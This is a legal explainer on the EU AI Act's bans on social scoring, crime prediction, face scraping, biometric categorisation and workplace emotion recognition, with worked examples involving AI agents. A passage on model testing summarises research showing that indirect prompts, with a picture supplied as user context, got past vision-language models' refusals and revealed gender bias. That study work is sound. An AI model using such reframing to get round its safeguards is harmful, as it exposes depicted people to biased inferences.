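**Evaluation or classification.** The European Commission counts a number, a ranking or a label as a score. Classification is broader than evaluation because it includes sorting people by traits such as age or height without judging them. The ban protects individuals and groups of people. It usually doesn't cover scores for companies, unless a score adds up judgements of individuals, such as all of a firm's employees, and directly affects them. It also doesn't cover passengers' star ratings of a driver unless an AI system combines them with other information to evaluate the driver.

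The phrase **"over a certain period of time"** could mean that the evaluation must continue for a while or that the data must span a period. The Commission chooses the second meaning and excludes a one-off rating based on one specific context. In its example of an evaluation that meets the condition, an asylum authority analyses camera and motion-sensor data from a refugee camp to judge which migrants might abscond. On this reading, a chatbot that reads five years of someone's posts in ten seconds also meets the condition, although a deployer could argue that the wording requires continuing evaluation.

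Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. Personal characteristics range from income and address to health and preferences, and may be known, inferred or predicted. The Commission considers it relevant to fairness whether a characteristic is known or inferred, since inferences are harder to verify. Language models make such inferences easily, for example when they describe somebody as "conscientious" based on holiday photographs and birthday messages.

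Social scoring is banned only if the score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment. Detrimental treatment involves some harm, but unfavourable treatment only means that a person is treated worse than others, for instance when an authority singles them out for inspection. Rewards for high scorers can also count, since everyone else is treated worse by comparison. The AI system's output need not be the only cause of the treatment, but it must play a sufficiently important role.

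The treatment must also meet at least one of two conditions: it takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. A welfare agency meets the first condition if it estimates the risk of benefit fraud from a claimant's behaviour on social platforms or the nationality of their spouse. The Commission's example of the second is a municipality that withdraws benefits from residents it considers untrustworthy, partly because they returned library books late.

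Both conditions can apply at once, as in an example that the Commission compares to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In the example, a tax authority uses criteria including low income and dual nationality to sort parents into categories of suspected fraud. It then stops their benefits and demands repayment, which leaves many families deep in debt. The Future of Privacy Forum describes another Dutch system, a register of fraud signals that the tax administration compiled from many sources. The Dutch data protection authority found that the register violated data protection law because it had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose. That law still applies to scoring that the AI Act does not ban.

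### Which ordinary scoring stays lawful

Point (c) does not distinguish between public and private actors. The Commission explains that scoring by public bodies can be especially serious because people depend on public services, but that companies can do similar harm. It contrasts lawful and prohibited practices in the same lines of business:

| Purpose | Lawful scoring | Prohibited scoring |
|---|---|---|
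| Loans | Using income, expenses and other relevant financial circumstances | Using unrelated personal characteristics to decide on a housing loan |
| Insurance | Raising a premium in proportion to dangerous driving recorded by a device in the car | Using unrelated spending data from a bank to price life insurance |
| Benefit fraud | Using lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit | Using internet connections or performance at work |

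An online shop may also offer faster refunds to customers who return few goods, as long as everyone else can still use the standard process. Targeted advertising is usually lawful if it uses relevant data and complies with other EU law.

Other legislation often determines which data are relevant. The Consumer Credit Directive, for example, limits creditworthiness checks to necessary and proportionate financial information and prohibits lenders from obtaining it from social networks. Where no such law exists, deployers must decide at their own risk. If a market surveillance authority investigates, the Commission expects the provider and the deployer to show, each within their responsibilities, that the data were related to the purpose and that any bad treatment was justified.

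### What the Court of Justice has said about scores

The Commission relies on the SCHUFA judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023) to explain "evaluation". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimated how likely people were to repay a loan by comparing them with others who had similar characteristics. The Court classified this as profiling under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Commission concludes that such a score may also be an evaluation under point (c).

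The case also concerned who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and a bank acts on it. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. The Court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's reasoning that people would otherwise lose protection, since a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Commission applies the same reasoning to point (c), so a score can count as leading to bad treatment even if a different organisation produced it.

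The two laws still have different thresholds. Arthur Cox, a law firm, points out that a credit score may meet the GDPR's test for an automated decision without breaching point (c), which applies only if there is also an unrelated context or disproportionate treatment.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, datenschutz notizen reports. The case was against the scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Giving such an explanation is difficult for anyone who lets a language model make the decision, because the reasons a chatbot gives for its ranking need not match how it arrived at the ranking. A deployer could therefore comply with point (c) and still break data protection law.

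### When predicting crime is banned

Recital 42 of the AI Act explains that point (d) rests on the principle that people should be judged on what they have done, not on what an AI system predicts from their profile or personality. The ban is stricter than point (c) in one respect, because it applies to the prediction itself, even if the data doesn't cover a period of time and the person isn't treated badly as a result.

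The ban covers only criminal offences, so an authority may use AI to predict minor traffic offences or irregularities in tax returns. It also doesn't cover predictions about places, such as where burglaries are likely. But a system that then counts a person's address in a high-crime district against them is assessing the person.

The Act bans predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Recital 42 lists examples of these, including nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. Almost any AI prediction about an individual fits that definition, so most cases depend on whether the prediction also has some other basis. The Commission says any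 other basis must be "real, substantial and meaningful", and its main example is objective, verifiable facts established beforehand.

In one of the Commission's examples, a police department rates children's risk of future violence based partly on the risk ratings of their siblings and friends, and then monitors the children. The Commission considers this likely prohibited because a child can receive a high rating without having done anything.

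**The exception for human assessment.** Point (d) does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. The facts must come before the use of the system. Suppose detectives suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they took part in online chats about buying guns. The detectives may use an AI system to combine the suspects' number-plate records with location data, but they may not use it to pick likely robbers from the population and then look for evidence against them.

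The Commission cites *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 judgment on the automated screening of air passengers, to explain what a human assessment involves. The Court of Justice required a person to review each match individually, using objective criteria, to find false positives and prevent discrimination. An officer who simply approves the system's output would not meet that standard.

The exception fits suspects better than people who might reoffend, because "involvement in a criminal activity" most naturally describes a crime that someone has committed or is preparing. The Commission still applies the exception to decisions on early release and pre-trial detention. In its detention example, the judge uses a risk tool based on age group, income and employment status as well as criminal history. The judge has other facts to consider, but a defence lawyer could reasonably argue that the Commission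 reads the exception too broadly here.

The Commission applies point (d) to private companies as well as the police if the companies carry out police functions, act on a police force's behalf, or are legally required to assess the risk of particular crimes. A bank that screens customers for money laundering falls outside the ban if it follows the relevant legislation, which specifies the data to use and requires human checks. A company that profiles customers to protect its own business also falls outside the ban if the connection with crime is only incidental.

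Whether the ban applies is less clear when a supermarket asks an agent which of its customers are likely to steal. The supermarket has no legal duty to make that prediction, which suggests that the ban does not apply, but the whole purpose of the request is to predict a specific crime. The Commission treats both factors as relevant without saying which prevails.

### What changes with a general-purpose agent

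A conventional scoring product has a fixed list of inputs and a fixed output format. With an agent, the deployer describes in a prompt whom to assess and for what purpose, and the agent may choose the sources itself.

**A written description can be a score.** An agent might write that one applicant "seems unreliable and may cause trouble" and that another "looks like a safe choice". These descriptions contain no numbers, but they label both applicants and rank one above the other. A deployer could object that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly and that a description is not a score. That objection is convincing for a neutral summary of someone's references, but weak where the text sorts people and the deployer acts on the result. Otherwise, anyone could avoid point (c) by asking for descriptions instead of numbers.

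A language model's prediction can rest "solely" on one person's profile even though the model has learned from a large amount of text about crime and human behaviour. In its treatment of group profiling, the Commission says that a system profiles an individual if it builds a picture of typical offenders from historical data and applies it to that individual. A model's general knowledge about offenders is therefore not an independent fact about the person in the prompt.

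An agent that chooses its own sources also creates problems for the deployer. An employer may ask it to rank staff by punctuality and receive a ranking based partly on their Facebook pages. The employer will struggle to show that the data were relevant if it did not limit or record the agent's sources.

### Can the provider be liable?

A provider is clearly responsible if it advertises the prohibited practice, for example by selling an agent as a way to check tenants' characters through social media. A letting agency could also become a provider if it saves its prompt as a ready-made assistant and offers it to landlords under its own name.

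The Commission's interpretation of point (c) is hard to apply to a provider that does not advertise the practice. The Commission says the link between score and treatment can exist before any harm occurs, if the system is "intended to or capable of" producing the adverse outcome. It also requires that somebody intends or uses the system to evaluate people, so "capable" should apply only once that condition is met. Without that condition, the interpretation would cover every chatbot that can rank names.

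The Commission's remark that providers may have few technical options covers point (d), on predicting crime, but not point (c), on scoring people. For chatbots, the remark seems to fit scoring rather than crime prediction. When a user asks whether a named person will commit a crime, the purpose is clear, so the provider can train the chatbot to refuse or to ask what facts the user already has. But a request to rank 20 people may come from a teacher, a football coach or a landlord, and the provider rarely learns how the user treats the person ranked last.

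A provider that allows crime predictions about named people on request therefore faces more legal risk than one whose chatbot ranks people for an undisclosed reason. Under point (d), the provider could still argue that it never put the chatbot into service for "this specific purpose". That argument is weaker if the provider sells a version of the chatbot to police forces.

### A landlord ranks applicants

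Suppose a landlord in Rotterdam has 30 applicants for a flat. She gives an AI agent their names and asks it to rank them by reliability, using their social media histories. The agent reads several years of posts. It puts one man last because he often goes to parties and has quarrelled publicly with a former employer. The landlord invites only the top five to a viewing.

She is a deployer, even if this is her only flat, because the Commission treats any activity that regularly brings a person economic benefit as professional. The ranking is an evaluation, the posts span several years, and the agent has inferred personality characteristics from social behaviour. The man ranked last has lost the chance to see the flat, which is unfavourable treatment whether or not he finds another one. The ranking clearly caused that treatment, because it decided who was invited.

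The landlord has breached point (c). Her best defence is that the posts were public and that reliability matters in a tenant. The fact that the posts were public helps her little, because the test concerns the context in which the data arose, and people write about parties for their friends. Reliability is a legitimate concern, but attending parties is weak evidence of whether someone will pay rent.

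The answer would be less certain if the agent had used only posts in which an applicant boasted about wrecking a previous flat. Those posts have an obvious connection with renting, which the Commission looks for, and refusing that applicant a viewing might well be proportionate. It would be safest to give the agent only proof of income and references from previous landlords, and to block it from searching for anything else.

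The agent's provider has probably not breached point (c) if it had taken reasonable precautions and did not know what the landlord was doing.

### A police officer asks about reoffending

An officer types a man's name, age, address and nationality into a general-purpose chatbot, adds that the man is unemployed and has been in prison, and asks how likely he is to reoffend. The chatbot replies that the risk is high, perhaps 70%.

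This assesses the risk that a person will commit a crime, which the Commission expressly says includes reoffending. Most of the information is personal characteristics. The prison sentence is a fact, but the officer has not said what it was for, when it ended or how the man has behaved since, so it is hardly a substantial basis for a prediction. The exception does not apply because the officer had made no assessment for the chatbot to support. The use breaches point (d), even if the officer ignores the answer.

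The police force is normally the deployer, but if the officer used a private account against orders, she may be the deployer herself. The force would then have a good argument that the system was never under its authority.

Now suppose the officer is supervising the man after his release. She has read his court file, recorded two missed appointments and a breach of his curfew, and concluded that the risk has increased. She gives the chatbot these records and asks whether she has overlooked anything. The Commission's interpretation allows this because the officer made the assessment first and based it on facts that others can check. Her use of the chatbot must then meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and data protection law may still prevent her from uploading the file.

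In the hardest case, which lies between these two, the officer pastes in a complete criminal record and asks for a percentage before forming her own view. The convictions are objective, and they may be substantial enough that the prediction no longer rests "solely" on a profile. But the express exception is unavailable because no human assessment exists yet. Nobody can tell how much the chatbot's answer depended on the convictions and how much on the man's address. Unless the force can show that the convictions made a real difference to the answer, it should assume that the ban applies.

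## When is reading faces, voices and emotions banned?

The four biometric bans in Article 5(1) depend mainly on what somebody does with a system's abilities, so a company can, with suitable safeguards, lawfully sell a general-purpose system that recognises faces, judges moods and guesses a stranger's religion. The bans cover building a facial recognition database by scraping the internet (point (e)), inferring emotions at work or in education (point (f)), sorting individuals by race, beliefs or sexual orientation (point (g)), and identifying passers-by live for the police (point (h)). An ability that a model acquired in training without anybody planning it does not breach any of these bans by itself, though it can satisfy one of the conditions in point (f).

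Most of these bans concern biometric data, which Article 3(34) defines as personal data resulting from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission counts faces, voices, gait, heartbeats, eye movements and typing rhythm among these characteristics. Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act does not require that the data allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Three seconds of speech can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act if software analyses the tone, even if the recording could never identify the speaker.

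A multimodal model, which handles images, sound or video as well as text, converts a photograph or recording into numbers before it answers. This conversion presumably counts as technical processing, at least when the answer concerns the person's face or voice.

### Scraping faces from the internet

Point (e) bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping, the indiscriminate automatic copying of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. In the Commission's main example, a company's scraper searches social media for pictures that contain faces and saves them with their web address, location and sometimes the person's name. The company converts each face into a mathematical representation so that a customer can upload a picture and look for a match. Posting a photograph is not consent to its inclusion in such a database, so the company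 cannot defend itself by arguing that people published the pictures themselves. Respecting websites' opt-out instructions does not make the scraping targeted.

The ban does not cover a targeted search, such as one for a single criminal or for a defined group like trafficking victims whose pictures appear in advertisements. Searching one group after another is banned if the result is the same as indiscriminate scraping. An investigator could ask an AI agent for other pictures of one missing debtor without breaching point (e), but not for the faces of everyone in Ghent, district by district. A request for the faces of all the supporters of a football club is harder to classify. The Commission's example of a permitted group is a class of crime victims, so a club with several hundred thousand supporters would be difficult to defend as a target.

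Searching the internet for matches to a single uploaded picture also counts as targeted, and the Commission doubts that the matches would form a database. A chatbot with an image search tool can therefore look up one photograph without breaching point (e), though data protection law may still restrict the search.

**Training generative models.** Developers may scrape large numbers of faces to build a model that generates pictures of fictitious people because, in the Commission's view, such a system does not lead to the recognition of real people. The Commission also excludes from the scraping ban collections of faces used to train or test models without identifying anyone. The transparency rules in Article 50 may apply to the resulting system, and data protection law still applies to the scraping.

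These exclusions do not settle whether the ban covers training a multimodal model on photographs captioned with people's names, which may enable the model to name a well-known face. The Commission's wording supports either answer. A database comes under the ban if someone *can* use it for facial recognition, even if it has other purposes, but a collection of faces is exempt if nobody *does* use it to recognise people.

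The Commission also describes a facial recognition database as one that can match a face against the faces stored in it. A folder of captioned pictures cannot do that without software to compare faces, so the folder alone should not breach point (e). The trained model is not obviously a database either, since its parameters are not a collection of pictures organised for search and retrieval. A developer would have a much weaker defence if it scraped faces indiscriminately and built a searchable face index to support a "who is this?" button.

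The Commission says that point (e) applies only to tools for untargeted scraping, not to every tool that could be used to build a face database, so the ability to scrape is not enough for a breach. An agent that can browse the web and save pictures is a general tool, and whoever instructs it to fill a recognition database is the one using it for the banned practice.

Point (e) does not cover voice samples, so a company could scrape recordings of speech to build a speaker recognition database without breaching it. It also does not cover face databases that existed before February 2025, unless their owners expand them through untargeted scraping with AI. Neither limit makes it lawful to keep the data. The Commission maintains that data protection law provides no legal basis for untargeted scraping of faces with AI.

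### Identifying people live for the police

Point (h) bans the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, such as when police compare live footage with a face database. Remote biometric identification means recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. A passport gate falls outside this definition because travellers step up to it knowingly and it only checks that they are who they claim to be. Systems that recognise people by their voice or the way they walk can meet the definition.

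"Real-time" identification includes short delays. The Commission considers a delay significant at least when the person has probably left the place where they were recorded. Checking concertgoers as they arrive is real-time identification. Searching the recording after an incident at the concert is retrospective, and the Act allows it under other conditions.

The space must be physical, so point (h) does not cover identifying a suspect in a chat room. Shops, stations and stadiums count as publicly accessible, even if visitors need a ticket, but prisons and border control areas do not. A shopping mall that looks for shoplifters for itself is not engaged in law enforcement, but the ban applies if the police entrust it with the search.

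Point (h) prohibits only use, so a provider cannot breach it by selling a model that recognises faces. But a police force can create a prohibited system by connecting a multimodal assistant to a camera in a town square, giving it a folder of wanted persons' photographs and asking it to report any matches. The folder serves as the reference database, and the assistant compares faces against it. The Commission says that even covertly taking a single photograph of someone with a phone for an immediate database search can fall under the ban, depending on the circumstances. A chatbot that recognises a famous politician without consulting any stored pictures is probably outside point (h), because the Commission treats a reference database as indispensable.

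**The three exceptions.** The police may use real-time identification only where it is strictly necessary for one of these objectives, the last two of which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
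- locating or identifying a suspect in a serious crime listed in Annex II, if the maximum prison sentence for it in that country is at least four years.

Annex II includes murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, but not shoplifting or ordinary burglary. In one of the Commission's examples, police scan a neighbourhood for a burglar whom witnesses have described. They are looking for a particular suspect in a limited area and for a limited time, but the search is still unlawful because Annex II does not include the offence.

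A serious offence does not justify an open-ended search either. At a city festival, police may look for a drug trafficker if they have his photograph and reason to think he will be there, but they may not scan every visitor in the hope of finding someone on a long list of wanted people.

Paragraphs 2 to 7 set conditions on the exceptions. The police can rely on an exception only if their member state has passed a law that allows such use. A member state may allow fewer uses than the Act does, or none.

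If there is a national law, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. According to the Commission, they do not always need to know the person's name beforehand. For example, if they have a reference database of a terrorist group's members, they may look for whichever member is about to carry out a planned attack. They must weigh the harm they want to prevent against the effects on everyone the cameras will capture, and limit when, where and for whom they search. They must also assess the impact on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.

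A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance. Installing cameras that can recognise faces doesn't need authorisation, but using them to find a particular suspect does. The Commission cites case law in which a prosecutor involved in the investigation was not independent enough to authorise access to data, and suggests the same reasoning may apply here.

In an urgent case, the police may start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results, including any reference database they built specially for the search. After each use, the police notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities. Those authorities report every year to the Commission, which publishes annual reports based on the totals.

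Even with authorisation, nobody may take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. The Commission's example is arresting and imprisoning someone because of a facial recognition match without further checks. Officers could check whether the person was somewhere else at the time. Article 14(5) also requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it, unless this requirement is disproportionate under Union or national law.

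A multimodal assistant makes this safeguard easier to get wrong. It might report a match and explain that both pictures show a scar above the left eye. That explanation is part of the output, so it cannot independently confirm the match. An officer can check the output by looking for the scar in both pictures, but not by judging whether the explanation is convincing.

### Sorting people by race, beliefs or sexual orientation

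Point (g) bans biometric categorisation systems that sort people individually to work out their race, their sex life or sexual orientation, their political, religious or philosophical views, or whether they belong to a trade union. The list is exhaustive, so estimating a shopper's age or gender from her face does not breach point (g), even though it is biometric categorisation.

The Commission treats a system that claims to deduce race from a person's voice as prohibited, but not one that sorts people by skin or eye colour. Clothes, headscarves, crosses and social media activity are not biometric data, so point (g) does not cover conclusions drawn from them. But the Commission does give a system that claims to infer religion from tattoos or faces as an example of the ban. The words "claims to" suggest that a provider cannot defend itself by proving that its product does not work.

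The distinction between a face and a headscarf is hard to apply to a multimodal model. If a security firm uploads a photograph of a woman in a headscarf and asks whether she is Muslim, the model receives both her face and the headscarf, and its answer may depend on either. An authority has to prove that biometric data contributed to the answer. It could edit out the headscarf and repeat the question. If the model still mentioned religion, that would be stronger evidence that it used biometric data than if it stopped.

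The ban has three main limits:

- It covers only individuals, so describing a crowd as a whole does not breach it.
- People may label or filter lawfully acquired biometric datasets. A developer may, for example, label faces by ethnic group to check that its training data represents each group adequately, and police may sort suspected child abuse images by eye colour or scars to identify victims.
- A feature is not biometric categorisation if it is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. The Commission includes filters that let shoppers try on a product virtually. It does not include a function that guesses users' politics from their photographs so that a platform can send them targeted political messages.

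A model's unplanned ability to guess race or religion does not breach point (g). Article 3(40) defines biometric categorisation by the purpose of assigning people to categories, and the Commission describes the ban as covering only systems with the objective of deducing a listed trait. A general image assistant does not have that objective unless somebody directs it to deduce such a trait.

Providers nevertheless have less excuse here than with emotion recognition. Point (g) applies in every setting, so it does not matter that the provider cannot see where a customer uses the system. When a user uploads a portrait and asks whether the man in it is gay, the problem is clear from the request, so the provider can feasibly train the system to refuse. Some users who ask such questions are private individuals without deployer duties, and a few are lawfully labelling a dataset, but neither group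 gives the provider a strong reason to answer everyone.

### What tests of multimodal models have found

Recent tests show that models can infer a good deal about people from pictures, but their results vary greatly by trait. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) gave six multimodal models synthetic social media material and asked them to infer 12 private attributes. Google's Gemini scored highest on seven of them. On attributes that people often mention or imply, such as occupation and hobbies, Gemini and Grok scored 78.39 and 64.50, but no model reached 6 on income.

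The test compared text alone with text and images together. The benefit of adding pictures varied by model and attribute, and was greatest for visible attributes. In one case, pictures raised the average score by more than 550%, to 28.53. The models also had posts to read, and the pictures could show much besides a person, so these scores do not measure what a model can learn from a face. Under point (g), it would matter whether an inference came from a face or from this other material.

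Whether a model answers depends heavily on the model. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested vision-language models, which take pictures and text, on extracting private information and reasoning about it. Phi-3-vision refused very often, especially in Chinese, while Qwen3-VL models rarely refused in most categories. Deployers can download all of these models, so a company can switch to another if one refuses its request. Frequent refusals also lower a model's score, so a poor score does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

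*Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem with GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among others. Existing bias tests ask directly about the person in the picture, and models often refused to answer. The researchers instead supplied the picture only as information about the user and asked for something else, such as a story, an explanation of a term or an exam answer, and none of the models refused. GPT-4o's stories still gave some jobs and fields of study mainly to one gender.

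So a model that declines to comment on a person's appearance may still be influenced by it. Point (g) does not list gender. If race influenced a model in the same way, an authority would struggle to show that the system had *categorised* anyone, and discrimination law would probably offer a better remedy.

Refusals can also be uneven. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked a GPT model to edit pictures of people to match a stated identity, and sent each request five times. The model refused requests with the word "gay" more often than those with "straight", and requests about Asian and Hispanic identities more often than those about Black or White ones. The study tested picture editing rather than trait inference, so it did not measure how accurately the model infers traits. It suggests, though, that a provider who wants to rely on refusals as a safeguard should test them separately for each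 trait in point (g), and more than once.

These four studies cover images and text, so they don't show how accurately a voice model detects anger in somebody's tone or how often it refuses to try, which an employer would need to know. Accuracy matters less for the ban on emotion inference than one might expect, because lawmakers adopted the ban partly on the assumption that the technology is unreliable.

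### Inferring emotions at work and in education

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act did not contain the ban in point (f), as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out. Recital 44 gives two reasons for the ban. The first is that the science is in doubt, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person varies over time. The second is that workers and students have little power to object when an employer or school monitors them.

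**Inferring emotions from text alone is outside the ban.** Point (f) refers to AI systems that "infer emotions" and does not mention biometric data. The Commission reads it as limited to inferences from biometric data, to keep it consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. Those rules depend on Article 3(39), which defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data. A chatbot that reads employees' emails and reports who sounds bitter is therefore outside point (f), but it would be covered if it drew the same conclusion from how they strike the keys.

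A trade union could reasonably object to the Commission's interpretation. Lawmakers chose not to use an available defined term in point (f), and an employee who knows that software is searching her messages for resentment is hardly freer than one whose face it monitors. The Commission's interpretation still seems more likely to prevail, because it makes the Act's rules consistent with each other and the scientific doubts in recital 44 are mainly about how people express emotions. But an employer who relies on it takes a risk, because the Commission's document is not binding.

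Whether point (f) applies to a voice system may depend on engineering that the employer never sees. Some assistants turn speech into text and give only the words to a language model, while others process the sound directly, including tone, pace and sighs. The Commission reads point (f) as covering emotions inferred from a recording but not from a bare transcript. Adding notes such as "shouting" or "voice trembling" to the transcript reintroduces biometric data. Telling a model that processes sound to consider only the words is a weak precaution, because the employer cannot easily check whether the sound affected the output.

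**What counts as an emotion.** The Commission reads the term broadly, includes intentions, and does not let anyone avoid the ban by calling anger an "attitude". Physical states and plainly visible expressions are outside, unless someone uses them to infer an emotion:

| Not an emotion inference | An emotion inference |
|---|---|
| A newsreader smiled 12 times | The newsreader was happy |
| An employee raised her voice | The employee was angry |
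| A driver is tired | A machine operator is bored |
| A student looked away from the exam | The student was anxious |

The ban applies in workplaces and education. Workplaces include offices, shops, cars and video calls, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. The Commission would apply it even to a tool that reads a team's mood in hybrid meetings to prevent conflict. In education, the ban covers institutions at all levels, including vocational schools, and also protects applicants for admission. A school breaches it by requiring students to use a language app that reads their emotions, but the ban doesn't cover someone who uses the same app to learn Spanish at home.

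The Commission interprets the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, the label that shows conformity with EU product rules. A general-purpose assistant is not normally CE-marked as a medical device, so an employer's use of one to look for depression among staff would not count as therapeutic. General monitoring of stress, burnout or well-being does not count as a medical reason either.

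Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer may measure whether workers are dangerously stressed or distracted while they operate hazardous machines, but only if less intrusive methods would not work. The employer may not use the data to assess their performance. Member states may give workers stronger protection, for example by ruling out the medical exception at work.

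The Commission is less clear about assistive uses. It says that emotion recognition may help autistic employees understand their colleagues or make work more accessible to blind or deaf people, and it places these uses under the exception for medical reasons. Suppose a blind employee wears smart glasses with a general assistant that describes a colleague's expression. If the CE mark requirement also covers this use, she may not be able to use the assistant. That would be odd, since the exception is meant to help people like her. The Commission's text can also be read more generously, as requiring the mark only for therapy.

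**A system isn't banned just because it can infer emotions.** The Commission says in a footnote that when a provider places a system on the market, technology "capable of inferring emotions" also counts as an AI system to infer emotions. Almost any voice assistant might meet that condition, but it is only one of four, and the ban applies only when all four are met. The system must also be for the workplace or education, and no exception may apply. This fits the Commission's assumption, described earlier, that a general-purpose system with this ability can be lawful.

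### A call centre looks for irritated employees

Suppose a travel company in Porto connects the Californian company's general voice assistant to its call centre. The assistant processes sound directly. A manager instructs it to listen to every call and flag employees who sound irritated, so that team leaders can speak to them.

The travel company is the deployer, and it breaches point (f) as soon as it starts using the assistant. Irritation is an emotion, and the assistant infers it from voices. The call centre is a workplace, even for staff who take calls at home. The Commission gives almost the same case as an example of the ban. Unlike in the earlier case of the insurer's agent, nobody can claim that the system inferred emotions without being asked.

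The ban applies to the company even if the manager wants to offer irritated staff a break, because general well-being is not a medical reason. Consent is not an exception either, and employees may find it hard to refuse. The ban also applies if half of the flags are wrong, because it covers attempts to infer emotions, whether or not they succeed.

The manager might try several changes:

Flagging irritated customers instead is outside point (f), and the Commission expressly mentions helping employees cope with angry callers as an example. It would still be high-risk. Because customers and employees speak on the same call, the company should analyse only the customer's audio channel. The Commission accepts that some systems aimed at other people will unavoidably pick up employees too, but the deployer must ensure those employees suffer no disadvantage.

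Counting raised voices by volume alone is not emotion recognition, but the ban applies if a manager uses the count to infer who is irritated.

**Working from transcripts.** If the company transcribes the calls without noting tone and asks a language model which employees were curt, point (f) does not apply under the Commission's interpretation. Data protection and employment law still apply, and the company should confirm that the model never receives the audio.

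An employee could use the assistant to practise difficult calls and learn how she sounds. The Commission allows this training only if the results do not reach the people responsible for personnel decisions and have no effect on her assessment, promotion or working relationship. Showing the results on a dashboard that team leaders can open would not meet these conditions.

The Californian company has probably not breached the ban if it sells the assistant for general use, excludes emotion inference at work in its terms, and acts when it learns of misuse. Its position is weaker if it sells a version for call centres, because it then knows the assistant will be used in a workplace. It can still offer to detect customers' moods, but since it controls the design, it could limit that function to the customer's channel by default. It breaches the ban itself if it advertises a "team mood" report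 to managers, as in the earlier example of the assistant for staff meetings.

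## How is one general-purpose system classified by risk?

The Act classifies AI systems by their intended use and general-purpose models by their capabilities, so one product can come under several sets of rules at once. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, draws the same distinction. In the Porto call centre example, the Act bans the travel company from using the voice assistant to infer employees' moods, treats inferring customers' moods as high-risk, and places few requirements on a company that uses the assistant only to transcribe calls. The provider of the underlying model has separate duties in all three cases.

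### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first, in Article 6(1), concerns products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product.

Suppose a lift manufacturer connects a general-purpose assistant to a lift's sensors so that it can stop the lift when a door jams. The assistant is then a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injuries. An assistant that only tells passengers which floor the dentist is on is not a safety component, because it has no safety function and its failure would endanger nobody.

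Most general-purpose assistants are more likely to become high-risk by the second route, Article 6(2). It refers to Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive, so a use isn't covered just because it relates to one of these areas. For example, the list includes software that filters job applications but not software that plans a staff canteen's menu.

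The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explain how the Commission interprets these rules. A system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, because the provider has to classify it before release. Adding a human who makes the final decision does not change the classification, because the Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems rather than an exemption.

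Article 6(3) does provide a way out for Annex III systems that have little influence on decisions. The provider has to show that the system is meant for at least one of four kinds of task, which might look like this in recruitment:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the post applied for;
- improving the result of finished human work, such as making a written assessment clearer without changing its conclusion;
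- detecting departures from earlier decisions, such as a rejection that doesn't fit how the firm treated similar applicants, which a person then properly reviews;
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing CVs.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. This rules out tools that rank applicants, because ranking is a form of profiling: it evaluates each person's abilities and likely performance from their data. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, likewise concludes that tools which score or rank candidates will typically be high-risk. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database.

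The exemption is harder to use for AI agents. The Commission would assess connected AI components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person, so a provider could not exempt a recruitment agent by splitting it into modules that each look harmless.

Under the Commission's approach, the linked actions must still serve an intended high-risk purpose. Suppose a manager gives an agent 80 applications and 12 interview slots and asks it to fill the calendar. Planning interviews is a procedural task, but the agent can complete it only by choosing 12 of the applicants. A provider that sells the agent for recruitment should expect this and classify the agent as high-risk. If the provider sells the agent for scheduling in general, the classification depends on how broadly the provider describes the product.

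### What follows from a broad description

Under paragraph 12 of the May 2026 draft, the Commission would treat a system as intended for high-risk uses too if its provider's materials present it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently excluding those uses. This applies particularly where the high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. Mondaq concludes that one high-risk use within a broad purpose makes the whole system high-risk.

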